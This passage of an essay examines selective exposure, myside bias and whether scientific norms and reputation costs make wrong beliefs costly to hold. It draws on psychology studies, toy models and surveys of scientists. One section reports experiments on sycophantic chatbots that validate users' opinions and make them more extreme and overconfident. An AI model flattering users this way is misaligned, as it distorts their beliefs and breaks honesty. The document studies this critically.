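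This reasoning works backwards, from an active brain region to a feeling. It would be safe only if the region were active when people felt pleasure and inactive otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is active in 80% of the moments people enjoy and 40% of those they don't. Seeing the activity would then double the odds of pleasure, so someone who was 50% sure that the partisans were enjoying themselves should become 67% sure.

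Activity in reward-related brain regions can be mistaken for enjoyment of an argument we agree with. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot report that these regions also respond to information, even about outcomes that people can't change. Westen's last slide solved a puzzle, so the response to it might have been satisfaction at getting an answer. Comparing it with the response to a neutral figure would only partly rule this out, because partisans are more curious about a contradiction in a candidate who matters to them.

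Even if the partisans enjoyed the explanation, they had refused to change their minds before they saw it, so the enjoyment can't have caused that refusal. At most, it could have strengthened their habit of refusing.

### How strongly people choose their own side

Hart and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling validated versus being correct*, pooled studies in which people could choose between information that supported their attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and information that challenged them. People preferred supporting information, with an average effect of d = 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). For political topics the effect was 0.46.

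Across the 91 studies in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people looked at an average of 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one. Dolores Albarracín, a psychologist who worked on the analysis, told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people will seek out the other side about one time in three. She compared them with buyers who love a house but still have it inspected. The preference for supporting items was stronger among people who were closed-minded or strongly committed to a belief, which fits what Taber and Lodge saw among their best-informed students.

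None of this shows whether people prefer arguments they agree with because they enjoy them or because they trust their own side's sources. The best evidence that pleasure plays a part comes from experiments that leave politics out. Psychologists asked people to make predictions, some of them arbitrary, and then let them choose what to read. People expected to enjoy being right, and they chose information that favoured whatever they had predicted. They can't have been defending a long-held belief or following sources they had learned to trust.

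A reader who skips an opponent's article may be busy, so to show that people are avoiding something, researchers need to make them give something up to avoid it. Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions*, did this with 202 Americans in September 2015, shortly after the Supreme Court had legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. Participants could read eight statements against their own view of same-sex marriage and enter a draw for 10 dollars, or read eight statements supporting their view and enter a draw for 7 dollars.

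Of the 202 people, 127 (63%) took the smaller prize. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage did so at nearly the same rate, 64% and 61%. In a repeat with 245 people, 62% took it.

The payment was tiny, although people often cite this result as proof that partisans will pay to avoid each other. If there was one prize and all 202 people had an equal chance of winning it, giving up 3 dollars cost each of them about a cent and a half on average, though Frimer and colleagues had not told them the odds. The researchers point out that they had no control condition with statements that neither supported nor opposed the reader's view. Without one, it is hard to tell how many people took the smaller prize for some other reason, such as finding familiar arguments easier to read. Even for so little money, more than a third of the participants agreed to read the other side.

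### Drawn to one side or put off by the other

The rest of Frimer and colleagues' research suggests that much of what looks like avoidance of opposing views is attraction to one's own side. They asked 190 Americans about seven subjects, including abortion, gun control and Donald Trump, and had them rate their interest in hearing from each side on a scale from −100 (very uninterested) to 100 (very interested). In 13 of the 14 groups, one for each side of each subject, people were clearly more interested in their own side, but their interest in the other side was often close to neutral.

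| Group | Interest in own side | Interest in the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of gun restrictions | 27 | −2 |
| Opponents of gun restrictions | 21 | −1 |
| Pro-choice | 8 | −21 |
| Pro-life | 29 | −3 |
| Opponents of Donald Trump | 21 | −29 |
| Supporters of Donald Trump | 65 | 20 |

A study in Canada before the 2015 election used undecided voters as a baseline. Supporters of the left-wing New Democratic Party and of the Conservatives were both more interested in their own side than undecided voters were, but only the New Democrats were less interested in the other side. American voters were about as keen to hear from the other party's supporters as they were to take out the rubbish, and keener than they were to have a tooth pulled.

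Across all the studies, the preference for one's own side was d = 0.62 among liberals and 0.58 among conservatives, a difference well within chance. These figures are larger than Hart's, but they are based mostly on people's stated interest, which may exaggerate what they would do. In a follow-up with 177 people, Coke and Pepsi fans showed the same preference, as did people who like aisle or window seats. Choosing an aircraft seat doesn't affect anyone's social standing, so tribalism can't explain all of the preference.

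A study of 727 people reading online news found a similar pattern. They were drawn to stories that supported their opinions and only slightly put off by stories that challenged those opinions. There was no sign that they abandoned a challenging story once they had opened it.

Enjoying arguments we agree with does less to stop the norms of science from making wrong beliefs too embarrassing to hold than avoiding arguments we disagree with does. Readers who merely prefer their own side's articles will still open a refutation if it is prominent enough, but readers who are trying to avoid the other side will not.

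### Expecting to feel worse than one does

Some people do avoid listening to the other side, and Frimer and colleagues asked another 236 Americans why. The participants expected that hearing an opponent's case would make them angry, take effort, and perhaps start a fight or harm the relationship. Those expectations partly explained their lack of interest.

People expect listening to their political opponents to feel worse than it does. Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019), in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, ran five studies with 2,455 people in total. Hillary Clinton voters overestimated how bad they would feel watching Donald Trump's inaugural address and reading statements by Trump voters. Both Democrats and Republicans made the same mistake about speeches by senators from the other party. They did so because they underestimated how much of what their opponents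 said they would agree with.

When Dorison and colleagues corrected these forecasts, selective exposure fell by 24 to 34%. That is a large effect for a simple correction that involved no social pressure. But two thirds to three quarters of the selective exposure remained, so most of it has some other cause.

Psychologists have often assumed that the cause is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding ideas that conflict. In *Looking for relief*, Kiil found that researchers have rarely tested this directly, and that most of the tests have not supported it. In a review, Minson and Dorison compare three reasons why opposing views might be unpleasant: they might threaten a person's self-image, they might take mental effort, or people might assume that they see the world as it is, which makes anyone who disagrees look mistaken. Minson and Dorison find the most evidence for the third, which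 psychologists call naïve realism.

If this is right, many people skip the other side's arguments because they expect those arguments to be bad. The cause is closer to a mistaken expectation than to a love of agreement, and these readers, like those who distrust the source, see nothing to be embarrassed about.

### From reading one side to believing it more

A person can weigh every article fairly and still go wrong by choosing which ones to read. Suppose a reader is 60% sure of some claim, and that each article supporting it is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is true, while each article against it is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false. If she reads three of each, they cancel out and she stays at 60%. If she instead has the average preference that Hart and colleagues found, about two to one, she reads four articles that agree with her and two that don't. Her odds rise from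 1.5 to about 3.4, and she ends up 77% sure. She wrongly treats the six articles as a fair sample of what people had written. If she remembered that she had picked them, she would discount the two extra supporting articles and stay near 60%.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, proved a general version of this. Someone who sees only examples chosen to fit their current guess, and takes them for a fair sample, grows surer of the guess whether it is right or wrong. Across many such people, the share who hold the right answer stays the same on average. To test this, the researchers showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. A chatbot then supplied more examples. When these fitted a person's guess, such as "numbers that go up by two", 8.4% found the rule. When they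 were chosen without regard to the guess, 29.5% did, though more of that group left before the end. When they were chosen to contradict the guess, 14.1% did, which was not reliably better than 8.4%.

Other experiments have used chatbots that agree or disagree with people. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 1,083 Americans discuss gun control with a chatbot that validated or challenged their view, while a comparison group discussed cats and dogs. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeing one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. People preferred the agreeing chatbot and thought it unbiased, so they had little reason to discount what it told them. In a further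 experiment, some chatbots offered facts and others only encouragement or disagreement. One-sided facts made people more extreme, but what they enjoyed was the validation. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result when they gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Their chatbot raised 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. People converged less with a version told to agree even more, but they did not move further apart, and they enjoyed it slightly less.

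Enjoyment and the hardening of opinion therefore have different causes, at least in Rathje's experiment. A one-sided supply of facts hardens opinion, and enjoyment matters mainly because it influences which facts people see. A single conversation has a small effect, two to four points, and nobody has shown that such effects last or add up over years of reading.

Selective exposure of the usual size also can't stop a reader from changing her mind if the evidence is lopsided enough. Suppose four in every five articles within her reach contradict her, and she is still 1.92 times as likely to open an article that agrees with her as one that doesn't. She will read about two opposing articles for each agreeable one. After six articles, if each counts for as much as before, her confidence falls from 60% to 40%, however much more she enjoys the two that agree with her.

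This assumes that she can find the opposing articles and gives them the same weight as the others. If her friends pass on only what they like, she may never see most of the refutations, and if they have taught her to distrust the people who write them, reading them will hardly change her mind.

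## How could the norms of science make a wrong belief costly to hold?

There is no reason to think scientists enjoy agreement less than other people do. If their fields still get rid of false beliefs, the reason is probably the rules they work under and what happens to people who break them. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of those rules in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which he wrote when Nazi physicists were contrasting "Aryan" science, which they considered sound, with the dogmatic science they attributed to everyone else.

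### Merton's four norms

Scientists had no written code, so Merton inferred one from their habits and from what made them indignant. Under universalism, one of its four parts, scientists judge a claim by impersonal standards, such as whether it fits with observation and existing knowledge, regardless of the nationality, religion or class of the person making it. Merton wrote that a Nuremberg decree cannot invalidate the Haber process, the method of making ammonia that a German chemist of Jewish birth had developed.

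He used "communism" to mean common ownership of findings. Under this norm, scientists must publish what they discover and keep no special right to use it. People admired Henry Cavendish for his talent, but the novelist Aldous Huxley thought him "selfish and anti-social" for leaving important discoveries unpublished.

Disinterestedness forbids scientists to bend their work to suit themselves. Merton thought that even scientists who are no more unselfish than other people find it in their interest to comply, because colleagues punish those who don't and because people who have taken the norm to heart feel guilty when they break it. Organised scepticism requires scientists to examine every claim by evidence and logic before accepting it, even on subjects that a church or a government treats as sacred.

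Merton explained the honesty of science much as Pinker explains its rationality. He believed that fraud was almost absent from science, but he saw no evidence that scientists were better people than anyone else. He thought the likelier reason was that scientists could check one another's results, and so policed one another "to a degree perhaps unparalleled in any other field of activity". He gave no figures for how rare fraud was and offered the explanation as a supposition.

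Merton's example of tribalism among scientists is less reassuring. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto that set off a quarrel with their French and English counterparts. Normally dispassionate researchers accused enemy scientists of national bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Merton points out that these attacks presupposed universalism, because national bias is an insult only to people who think science should be free of it. He is right, but the scientists who appealed to the norm were breaking it themselves, and the quarrel outlasted the war.

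Being wrong breaks none of the four norms. Scientists can punish a colleague for secrecy, fraud or chauvinism, but someone who openly publishes an honest mistake has done what the norms require. If the mistake still hurts the scientist who made it, the harm must come from something other than these norms.

### Credit for being right

A scientist cannot own a discovery the way an inventor owns a patent. Merton argued that a scientist's only property right is recognition, which is roughly proportional to how much the discovery adds to shared knowledge, as long as the system works reasonably well. Because recognition goes to whoever makes a discovery first, scientists fight over priority, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. Merton considered such disputes a normal result of the system.

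Under this system a false claim adds nothing to knowledge and so eventually earns no credit, while whoever exposes it has something new to publish. Critics therefore need no special love of truth. The philosopher Karl Popper argued similarly in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), in a passage reprinted in Idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016). He says that objectivity comes from "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" and cannot come from each one's efforts to be objective. A scientist may be convinced that a theory is unassailable, but colleagues and competitors will take that as a challenge. The philosopher David Hull concluded in 1988 that the rationality of science is a property of the group. Scientists seldom refute their own favourite ideas, and on Hull's account they don't need to, because their rivals will gladly do it.

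The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have studied how the pursuit of credit can spread scientists over competing theories. In a simplified version with invented numbers, nine scientists must choose between a theory with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance. One prize will go to a randomly chosen scientist among those who worked on the right theory. If all nine choose the likelier theory, each has a 6.7% chance of the prize. The first to switch would have a 30% chance, because she would be the only one working on the other theory. Others follow her until six work on the likelier theory and three on the other. Everyone then has a 10% chance, and nobody gains by switching. The group keeps testing both theories even though each scientist wants only the prize.

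Scientists have a reason to expose a rival's error because they can earn credit for doing so. The person who made the error has much less reason to concede, because they have already lost the credit for the finding. Continuing to defend it harms them further only if colleagues think less of people who do so and let it show.

### Knowing that everyone else has noticed

Pinker's 2025 book, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows . . .*, is about common knowledge. Nobody can think through an endless series of "I know that you know that I know". In an interview about the book, Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (2025), Pinker explains that people can get the same result in one step by seeing a conspicuous event while seeing others see it. A crowd demonstrating against a regime is one such event. In the story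 of the emperor's new clothes, the boy who says that the emperor is naked tells people nothing they hadn't seen, but now each of them knows that the others have seen it too.

Suppose a professor presents a famous finding of hers at a seminar. All thirty listeners have read that it failed a replication, but each suspects that the others haven't, and nobody wants to be the one to raise it with a senior colleague. The professor leaves without any sign that her standing has suffered. At her next seminar a student asks about the replication, and people nod. Everyone, including the professor, now knows that the rest of the room knew, though no one has learned anything new about the finding. From then on, a listener who praises the finding looks ignorant or servile, and the professor can't repeat it without knowing what the room thinks.

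Organised scepticism helps here because it makes the student's question routine, though it would be rude in most other settings. Published criticism has a similar effect, since its readers can assume that others in the field have seen it, but an anonymous referee's report may reach only the editor and the author.

People can also avoid common knowledge on purpose. In one of Pinker's examples from the interview, someone drinks whisky on a park bench from a bottle in a paper bag. Everyone knows what is in the bag, but it lets the police overlook the offence without openly conceding that the law doesn't apply. Colleagues could treat an eminent person's discredited theory the same way, by never mentioning it in his presence.

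The interviewer, economist Tyler Cowen, objected that real coordination rarely involves more than one or two rounds of "I know that you know", and that small changes in the assumptions of common knowledge models can change their results. Pinker accepted that most of the time people probably respond directly to a conspicuous signal, without working through what others know. Cowen also pointed out that somebody has to move first. Pinker agreed, and said the boy in the story can speak up because children don't yet fear ostracism as adults do.

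### A model of the price

A small illustrative model makes the argument easier to check. Let b be what a person gains by defending a belief, including friends' approval and the comfort of not admitting a mistake. Let c be the standing the person would lose if the whole audience thought the belief refuted, and let p be the share of the audience who think so. The person defends the belief until the loss, c × p, is greater than the gain, b.

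If b is 2 and c is 10, the person stops when p passes 0.2, because 0.2 × 10 = 2. In an audience of 50 colleagues, that takes 11 doubters. Now suppose a second audience, such as the readers of a popular blog, rewards the person for holding firm, which raises b to 12. Even if every colleague thinks the belief refuted, p × c is only 10, so the person never stops.

| Situation | b | c | p | Cost (c × p) | Does the person go on defending the belief? |
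|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of colleagues think it refuted | 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | Yes |
| A quarter think it refuted | 2 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | No |
| All think it refuted, but a second audience rewards it | 12 | 10 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| All think it refuted, but their respect hardly matters | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Merton worried about something like the second audience. Doctors and lawyers serve clients who often can't judge their work, he said, whereas scientists mostly answer to one another. When a scientist's relationship with the public becomes more important than the one with peers, the scientist has more incentive to evade the norms and peers have less control. In the model, b rises and c may fall.

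The person compares b with c × p, and only p can depend on whether the belief is true. If most colleagues wrongly think a true belief has failed, the person abandons it at the same value of p as a false one. The norms of science therefore make false beliefs harder to hold than true ones only if they also make colleagues fairly accurate about which beliefs have been refuted. Colleagues can also stigmatize ideas that are true or not yet settled.

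Common knowledge matters because people respond to the p they perceive. Suppose that 60% of colleagues privately think a belief has been refuted, but so few say so that its defender puts the figure at 10%. With b at 2 and c at 10, the expected penalty seems to be 1, and the defence continues. After a public failure, the defender's estimate rises to 60% and the expected penalty to 6, so the defence stops, although no colleague has changed their opinion of the belief. This is one reason to favour adversarial collaboration, which Pinker recommends. Opponents design a test that both agree will settle their dispute, so everyone knows beforehand what a refutation would look like.

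A person gives up a belief when p passes b divided by c, so a field can lower that threshold by raising c or reducing b. Suppose that b is 5 because keeping the belief gains the person 2 from friends and avoids an embarrassment worth 3 for admitting the mistake. If c is 10, the threshold is 0.5. Colleagues can lower it to 0.2 by shaming people much more harshly, which raises c to 25, or by making it painless to admit a mistake, which reduces b to 2. Researchers have tried to measure how much standing real scientists lose in each case.

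One scientist dropping a belief can also lead others to drop it. Suppose ten scientists are one another's only audience, judge p by the share of the group that has dropped the belief, and all have a c of 10. The evidence convinces one of them, who drops the belief whatever the others do. The other nine gain 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 8.5 from defending it. Now p is 0.1 and the cost is 1, which is enough to move the scientist who gains 0.5. That raises p to 0.2 and the cost to 2, so the next one drops the belief, and so on until all ten have. But if the scientist who gained 0.5 had gained 1.2 instead, nobody would have followed the first, and nine of the ten would still be defending the belief despite the same evidence. Cowen's complaint about fragile models applies here, and it may apply to real fields too, if one person can cause two fields with equally strong evidence to end up with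 different beliefs.

### Why a group can need its stubborn members

Making it hard to defend an unpopular belief is useful when the belief is false but harmful when it is true, as in the history of stomach ulcers. German bacteriologists suggested in 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, using a stain that shows the bacterium poorly. He found no bacteria and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Most researchers then dropped the idea and worked on stomach acid. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but couldn't publish his results, and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacterium in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall, frustrated by the disbelief, drank a solution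 of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

This could have happened without anyone behaving badly. Palmer's study was large and careful, and it was reasonable for each researcher to believe it. But because they all believed it at once, hardly anyone was left to find out that it was wrong.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has modelled this kind of failure with a problem from statistics, the two-armed bandit. A group of researchers faces a slot machine with two arms, one of which pays slightly better. In each round, every researcher pulls the arm that currently looks better to them many times and reports the results to some or all of the others. They then revise their beliefs about the arms by Bayes' theorem. An unlucky run can make the better arm look worse to everyone. The researchers then stop pulling it, so they get no new evidence about it and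 never correct the mistake.

Zollman found that groups whose members each heard from only two neighbours settled on the better arm more often than groups in which everyone heard everything. News of an unlucky run on the better arm spread slowly, so somebody was usually still pulling it when its results improved. Very strong initial opinions also helped if everyone heard everything, but when researchers were both very stubborn and poorly connected, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed that the advantage of hearing less depends heavily on the model's settings. The more general finding, that groups do well when their members disagree for a while and then stop, has held up better. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024),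 Smaldino and colleagues argue that many arrangements that help teams solve problems work this way.

Myside bias is another source of temporary disagreement. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think it may even have evolved because it helps groups. People who disagree have to find good arguments for their own positions, so together they produce a better set than any of them would alone, as opposing lawyers do. The philosopher Uwe Peters similarly argues that values that push a scientist towards a fixed conclusion can harm that person's thinking and still make science more reliable.

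The division of labour fails if everyone starts on the same side, since no one then prepares the other case. It also fails if the advocates are too biased to listen to each other. Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives?* recommends putting open-minded people in roles such as judge, moderator and editor, where they can limit the effects of other people's bias. On this view, a field can tolerate many partisan authors as long as few of its editors are partisan.

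*Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) adds confirmation bias to the slot-machine model to test whether it could help without any arguing. The better arm pays 50% of the time and the worse one 49.9%. Over 1,000 pulls, the better arm produces one extra win on average, while luck typically moves an arm's total by about 16 either way. If each arm gets 1,000 pulls, the worse one comes out ahead nearly half the time.

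The simulated researchers always accept their own results but sometimes reject a colleague's, and they do so more often the less likely the result seems to them. If a researcher thought a result had a 10% chance of occurring, they accept it 56% of the time with mild bias and 18% of the time with the strongest bias in the study. Over 1,000 simulated groups at each setting, stronger bias led more groups to the better arm, because researchers who liked that arm took longer to give up on it and so kept testing it. Stronger bias also slowed agreement. Every unbiased group had agreed within 10,000 rounds, but a few of the most biased groups had not done so after 30,000.

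Bias helps less when the two arms are easy to tell apart or the group is large, because most groups then succeed without it. In this version of the model, researchers always have some chance of accepting an unwelcome result, so they can all still influence one another. When Gabriel and O'Connor changed the rule so that researchers threw out every result they considered too unlikely, some who preferred the worse arm never accepted the evidence against it. Their groups split permanently, and with enough bias, fewer researchers held the correct belief than in unbiased groups.

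The researchers in these models change their minds because of evidence and lose nothing by holding out, so a group can correct its errors without the embarrassment that the third step of the argument relies on. Together with the cost model, these models also suggest that a heavy penalty can come too early. After a study like Palmer's, p rises quickly, and if c is high, the few people who would have kept testing the other theory give up too. Embarrassment would probably do the most good after a group has tested its options thoroughly, but it is hard for anyone inside a field to know when that is. Funding bodies can reduce the problem by paying some researchers to work on unfashionable theories, so that this work doesn't depend on stubborn people.

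### How distrust splits a field

In a theorem that Pinker and Cowen also discussed, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same prior must agree if their current estimates are common knowledge, even if they never show each other their evidence. So if two scientists keep disagreeing openly, either they started from different priors or at least one of them doubts the other's judgment. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models that doubt.

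Their case is Lyme disease, an infection that ticks carry and that a short course of antibiotics usually cures. Some patients report pain, exhaustion and confusion for years afterwards. A minority of doctors believe that the infection persists in these patients and that long courses of antibiotics help. Most doctors disagree, and point to controlled trials in which long courses did not help. The minority point to animal experiments in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Allen Steere, who first identified the disease in the 1970s, was receiving death threats from patients by the 1990s because he had warned that doctors were overdiagnosing it. Both groups seem to want to help the patients, and both have access to the same studies. But the majority regard the others as quacks, and the minority think the majority are serving industry.

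Researchers in this model again choose between two options, one well understood and one that is in fact better. Each researcher tries the second only if they are at least 50% confident that it is better. Everyone sees everyone's results. The new assumption is that researchers trust a colleague's data less the further the colleague's opinion is from their own. Beyond a certain distance, they ignore the data altogether.

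Suppose a believer is 60% sure that a new treatment is better, a sceptic is 20% sure, and researchers ignore anyone whose confidence differs from theirs by 50 points or more. The treatment works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. The believer tries it on ten patients and it works for seven. That result is about five times as likely if the treatment is better, so the believer's confidence rises to 88%. If the sceptic fully trusted the data, her confidence would rise to 56% and she would start trying the treatment herself. But under O'Connor and Weatherall's formula, she discounts the report heavily because the two are 40 points apart, and her confidence rises only to 27%. Although both have moved in the right direction, the gap between them is now 61 points. The sceptic will ignore everything the believer reports unless somebody with an opinion between theirs persuades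 her.

Without this distrust, every simulated community reached agreement, usually on the better option. With it, 40% of communities agreed on the truth, 10% agreed on the wrong answer and 50% split permanently, averaged over all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried. They warn against relying on the exact figures, which depend on the choice of settings. When distrust was mild enough that nobody was ignored entirely, every community could still agree, but agreement took two or three times as long. Stronger distrust left more people with the false belief. In another version, researchers moved away from whatever was reported by colleagues whose beliefs were far from their own, and the outcome was usually worse still. That version is less realistic if backlash is as rare as Guess and Coppock's experiments suggest.

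Distrust also makes it less embarrassing to be wrong. Suppose 60 out of 100 doctors think a treatment is useless, but its defender no longer cares what they think and listens only to the other 40. For that defender, p is close to zero, and no amount of criticism from the majority will raise it. Grateful patients may also increase b. The defender might sincerely feel no embarrassment, even if the majority reasonably feel that they have publicly refuted the treatment.

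Scientists can't solve this by trusting everyone. In 1954 the heads of the big American tobacco companies set up a research committee that claimed to study the health effects of smoking but spread misleading results. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which one agent keeps reporting skewed data. The group does much better if its members can learn to discount sources whose results look implausible. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that discounting sources whose results keep differing from most other people's would be safer than judging people by their opinions. That takes more work, because a scientist has to compare many sources instead of just asking which side somebody is on.

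For Lyme disease, they propose that a neutral group, perhaps researchers convened by the National Science Foundation, should review the evidence. In the example above, a reviewer who was 55% sure of the treatment would be 33 points from the believer and 28 from the sceptic, so both would listen. The review would also give the two sides a shared audience whose respect each might not want to lose. But the reviewer has to change the sceptic's mind gradually. If the evidence made the reviewer 90% sure while the sceptic was still at 27%, she would stop listening to the reviewer too.

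## Do scientists lose standing by being wrong, and do they change their minds?

During the 2010s, psychologists began to measure how colleagues treat scientists who turn out to be wrong, and how those scientists expect to be treated. Psychology laboratories were repeating well-known experiments and often failing to get the original result. Some of the scientists who had run the original experiments complained of bullying, and others worried about their reputations.

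### What scientists expect their colleagues to think

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists, to imagine a failed replication. They randomly assigned each scientist one of four scenarios, which involved either a finding of the scientist's own that they were proud of or somebody else's finding. In every scenario, an independent laboratory failed to replicate the finding, first in a large study and then with a changed method, and announced in a paper and a blog post that the original result was probably a fluke. Whoever had made the finding then replied online, saying either that they seemed to have been wrong or that they doubted the replication and still thought the effect was real.

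The scientists then rated 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered whether people would suspect questionable methods in the original study, want the scientist's other work investigated, consider the person a good scientist, or refuse to collaborate. Fetterman and Sassenberg scored the answers so that a higher number meant a worse reputation.

Scientists who imagined that their own finding had failed expected a score of 2.87, while those who judged somebody else gave 2.24. The gap was about as large as the typical spread of answers within each group, and it was widest when the question was about suspicion of the scientist's other work.

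| What the statements concerned | Expected for oneself, after admitting error | Expected for oneself, after refusing | Given to another who admitted error | Given to another who refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original finding | 2.74 | 3.01 | 2.04 | 2.55 |
| The scientist's other work | 3.04 | 2.86 | 2.05 | 2.27 |
| Scientific reputation | 2.63 | 2.83 | 2.03 | 2.33 |
| Social reputation | 2.93 | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.34 |
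| All 15 statements | 2.85 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.38 |

People who judged somebody else were kinder to a scientist who admitted error than to one who did not (2.09 against 2.38). Most of the difference came from their being less inclined to suspect questionable methods behind the original study. Fetterman and Sassenberg think admitting a mistake makes people look honest in general, while refusing looks like hiding something. Admission made hardly any difference to the social score, which included willingness to collaborate.

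Scientists who imagined themselves in the same position barely saw this benefit. They expected a score of 2.85 if they admitted error and 2.90 if they didn't, which is no real difference. They expected admission to do more harm than refusal only to their social reputation and to trust in their other work, and both differences were small enough to be chance. Other people judged refusal 0.29 points worse than admission, but the scientists expected a gap of only 0.05, so concern for their reputation gives them little reason to concede even though conceding would help.

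The 2.87 and 2.24 are less comparable than they look, because one group predicted what "other scientists" would think and the other described what they themselves would think. People may overestimate their own fairness, in which case the first group's more pessimistic prediction could be closer to the truth. Fetterman told Retraction Watch, in *Having non-replicable data may not hurt your rep, says study*, that calling the second group's answers the "actual" judgments was a bit of a stretch, because everyone was reading about hypothetical events. Participants were also self-selected, largely through Twitter, where scientists who favour replication may be more active. And since every scenario included a failed replication, the experiment can't show how much the failure itself harms a scientist's reputation, or whether admitting the error restores it.

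The scientists also showed a little myside bias. Fetterman and Sassenberg asked them to rate themselves on a scale from 1 ("hardcore replicator") to 5 ("replications are unimportant"). Those who had imagined a failed replication of their own finding averaged 2.43, compared with 2.19 for those who had imagined a failed replication of somebody else's.

### The price of a failed finding and the price of a bad reply

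Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers. Respondents were first told only that "Researcher X" had found and published an interesting result, and rated X's ability and ethics and how likely the result was to be true. They then read about eight things that might happen next and gave new ratings after each. The first ratings provide a baseline for separating the effect of being wrong on a scientist's reputation from the effect of how the scientist responds.

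When another researcher replicated the study, the American adults raised their ratings of X's ability and ethics by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. When the replication failed, the ratings fell slightly to moderately, and most if X criticised the replication. But if X responded by agreeing that the original result might be wrong, or by running a new study to find out why the results differed, the ratings rose above where they had started, and the ethics rating rose more than it had after a successful replication.

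The same was true when X personally failed to repeat the result. Publishing the failure raised X's ability rating by 0.26 standard deviations and ethics rating by 0.44, while dismissing it lowered them by 0.34 and 0.29. In both cases people became less confident in the finding, so they could doubt a claim while thinking better of the person who made it.

Publishing the result and moving on to other questions hurt X's reputation most, lowering ratings of X's ability by half a standard deviation and of X's ethics by 0.40. The psychology researchers largely agreed with the public's ratings but judged X less harshly for moving on. This is common in their profession, and they may know how little reward there is for going back to an old result.

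*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) cites the same survey as a sign that scientists' fears may be justified. That reading is compatible with the more optimistic one, because a failed replication hurts a scientist's reputation but a good response can more than make up for it. The survey also found that when scientist X responded to a failed replication by running a follow-up study, people became slightly more confident in the original finding than they had been at the start, without knowing the follow-up's result. A scientist could exploit this by running new studies of a failed claim for years.

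Ebersole and colleagues gave people no other information about X, and they acknowledge that real cases are messier. If the replicators had a conflict of interest, for example, criticising them might not harm X. They also suggest that scientists remember the bitter cases too well. In 2014 the journal *Social Psychology* published a special issue of replications, and one of them led to accusations and name-calling on social media. The 14 other articles, most of which also reported failed replications, led to ordinary scientific debate. In another case, the psychologist Matthew Vess declined a journal's invitation to respond to two failed replications of his work, and wrote that he agreed with the decision to publish them.

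Scientists also have more at stake than their colleagues' approval. The survey asked people to compare a scientist whose results were "boring but certain" with one whose results were "exciting but uncertain". By wide margins, the psychology researchers called the reliable scientist better and more ethical, but expected the exciting one to be more likely to get a job, keep it and become celebrated. They were more than twice as likely to say they *should* be the reliable scientist as the exciting one, but only slightly more likely to say they would rather be the reliable one. If they are right about the job market, a young scientist can gain more from an exciting but uncertain finding than they lose from colleagues' disapproval.

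### How the public sees a scientist who admits error

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies with 702 people, in which researchers who criticised their own work came across as more trustworthy and credible than researchers who didn't. This contradicts the worry scientists might have that admitting error would make them look incompetent to people outside their field. In the second study, most of the difference arose because people marked down the researchers who offered no self-criticism, which fits the pattern among scientists.

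Fetterman's team later tested this in five experiments on 2,420 Americans, who read invented news stories about a professor whose finding had failed to replicate. Depending on the story, the professor admitted being wrong, stood by the finding or had no comment. Readers rated the professor who admitted error as more expert, more honest and more benevolent. In two of the three experiments that asked about funding, they were also more willing for the government to fund that professor's research than the research of one who had no comment.

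Fickman's university press release, *Common: Being Wrong. Less Common: Admitting It*, reported that admitting error also increases the public's trust in science. The experiments support this only indirectly. Readers who found the professor trustworthy also tended to trust science more, but those who read an admission did not trust science significantly more than those who read a refusal. In the last experiment, readers of an admission were slightly less willing to fund science in general than readers who learned that nobody had asked the professor for a response. It is unclear whether admitting an error benefits the field as well as the scientist.

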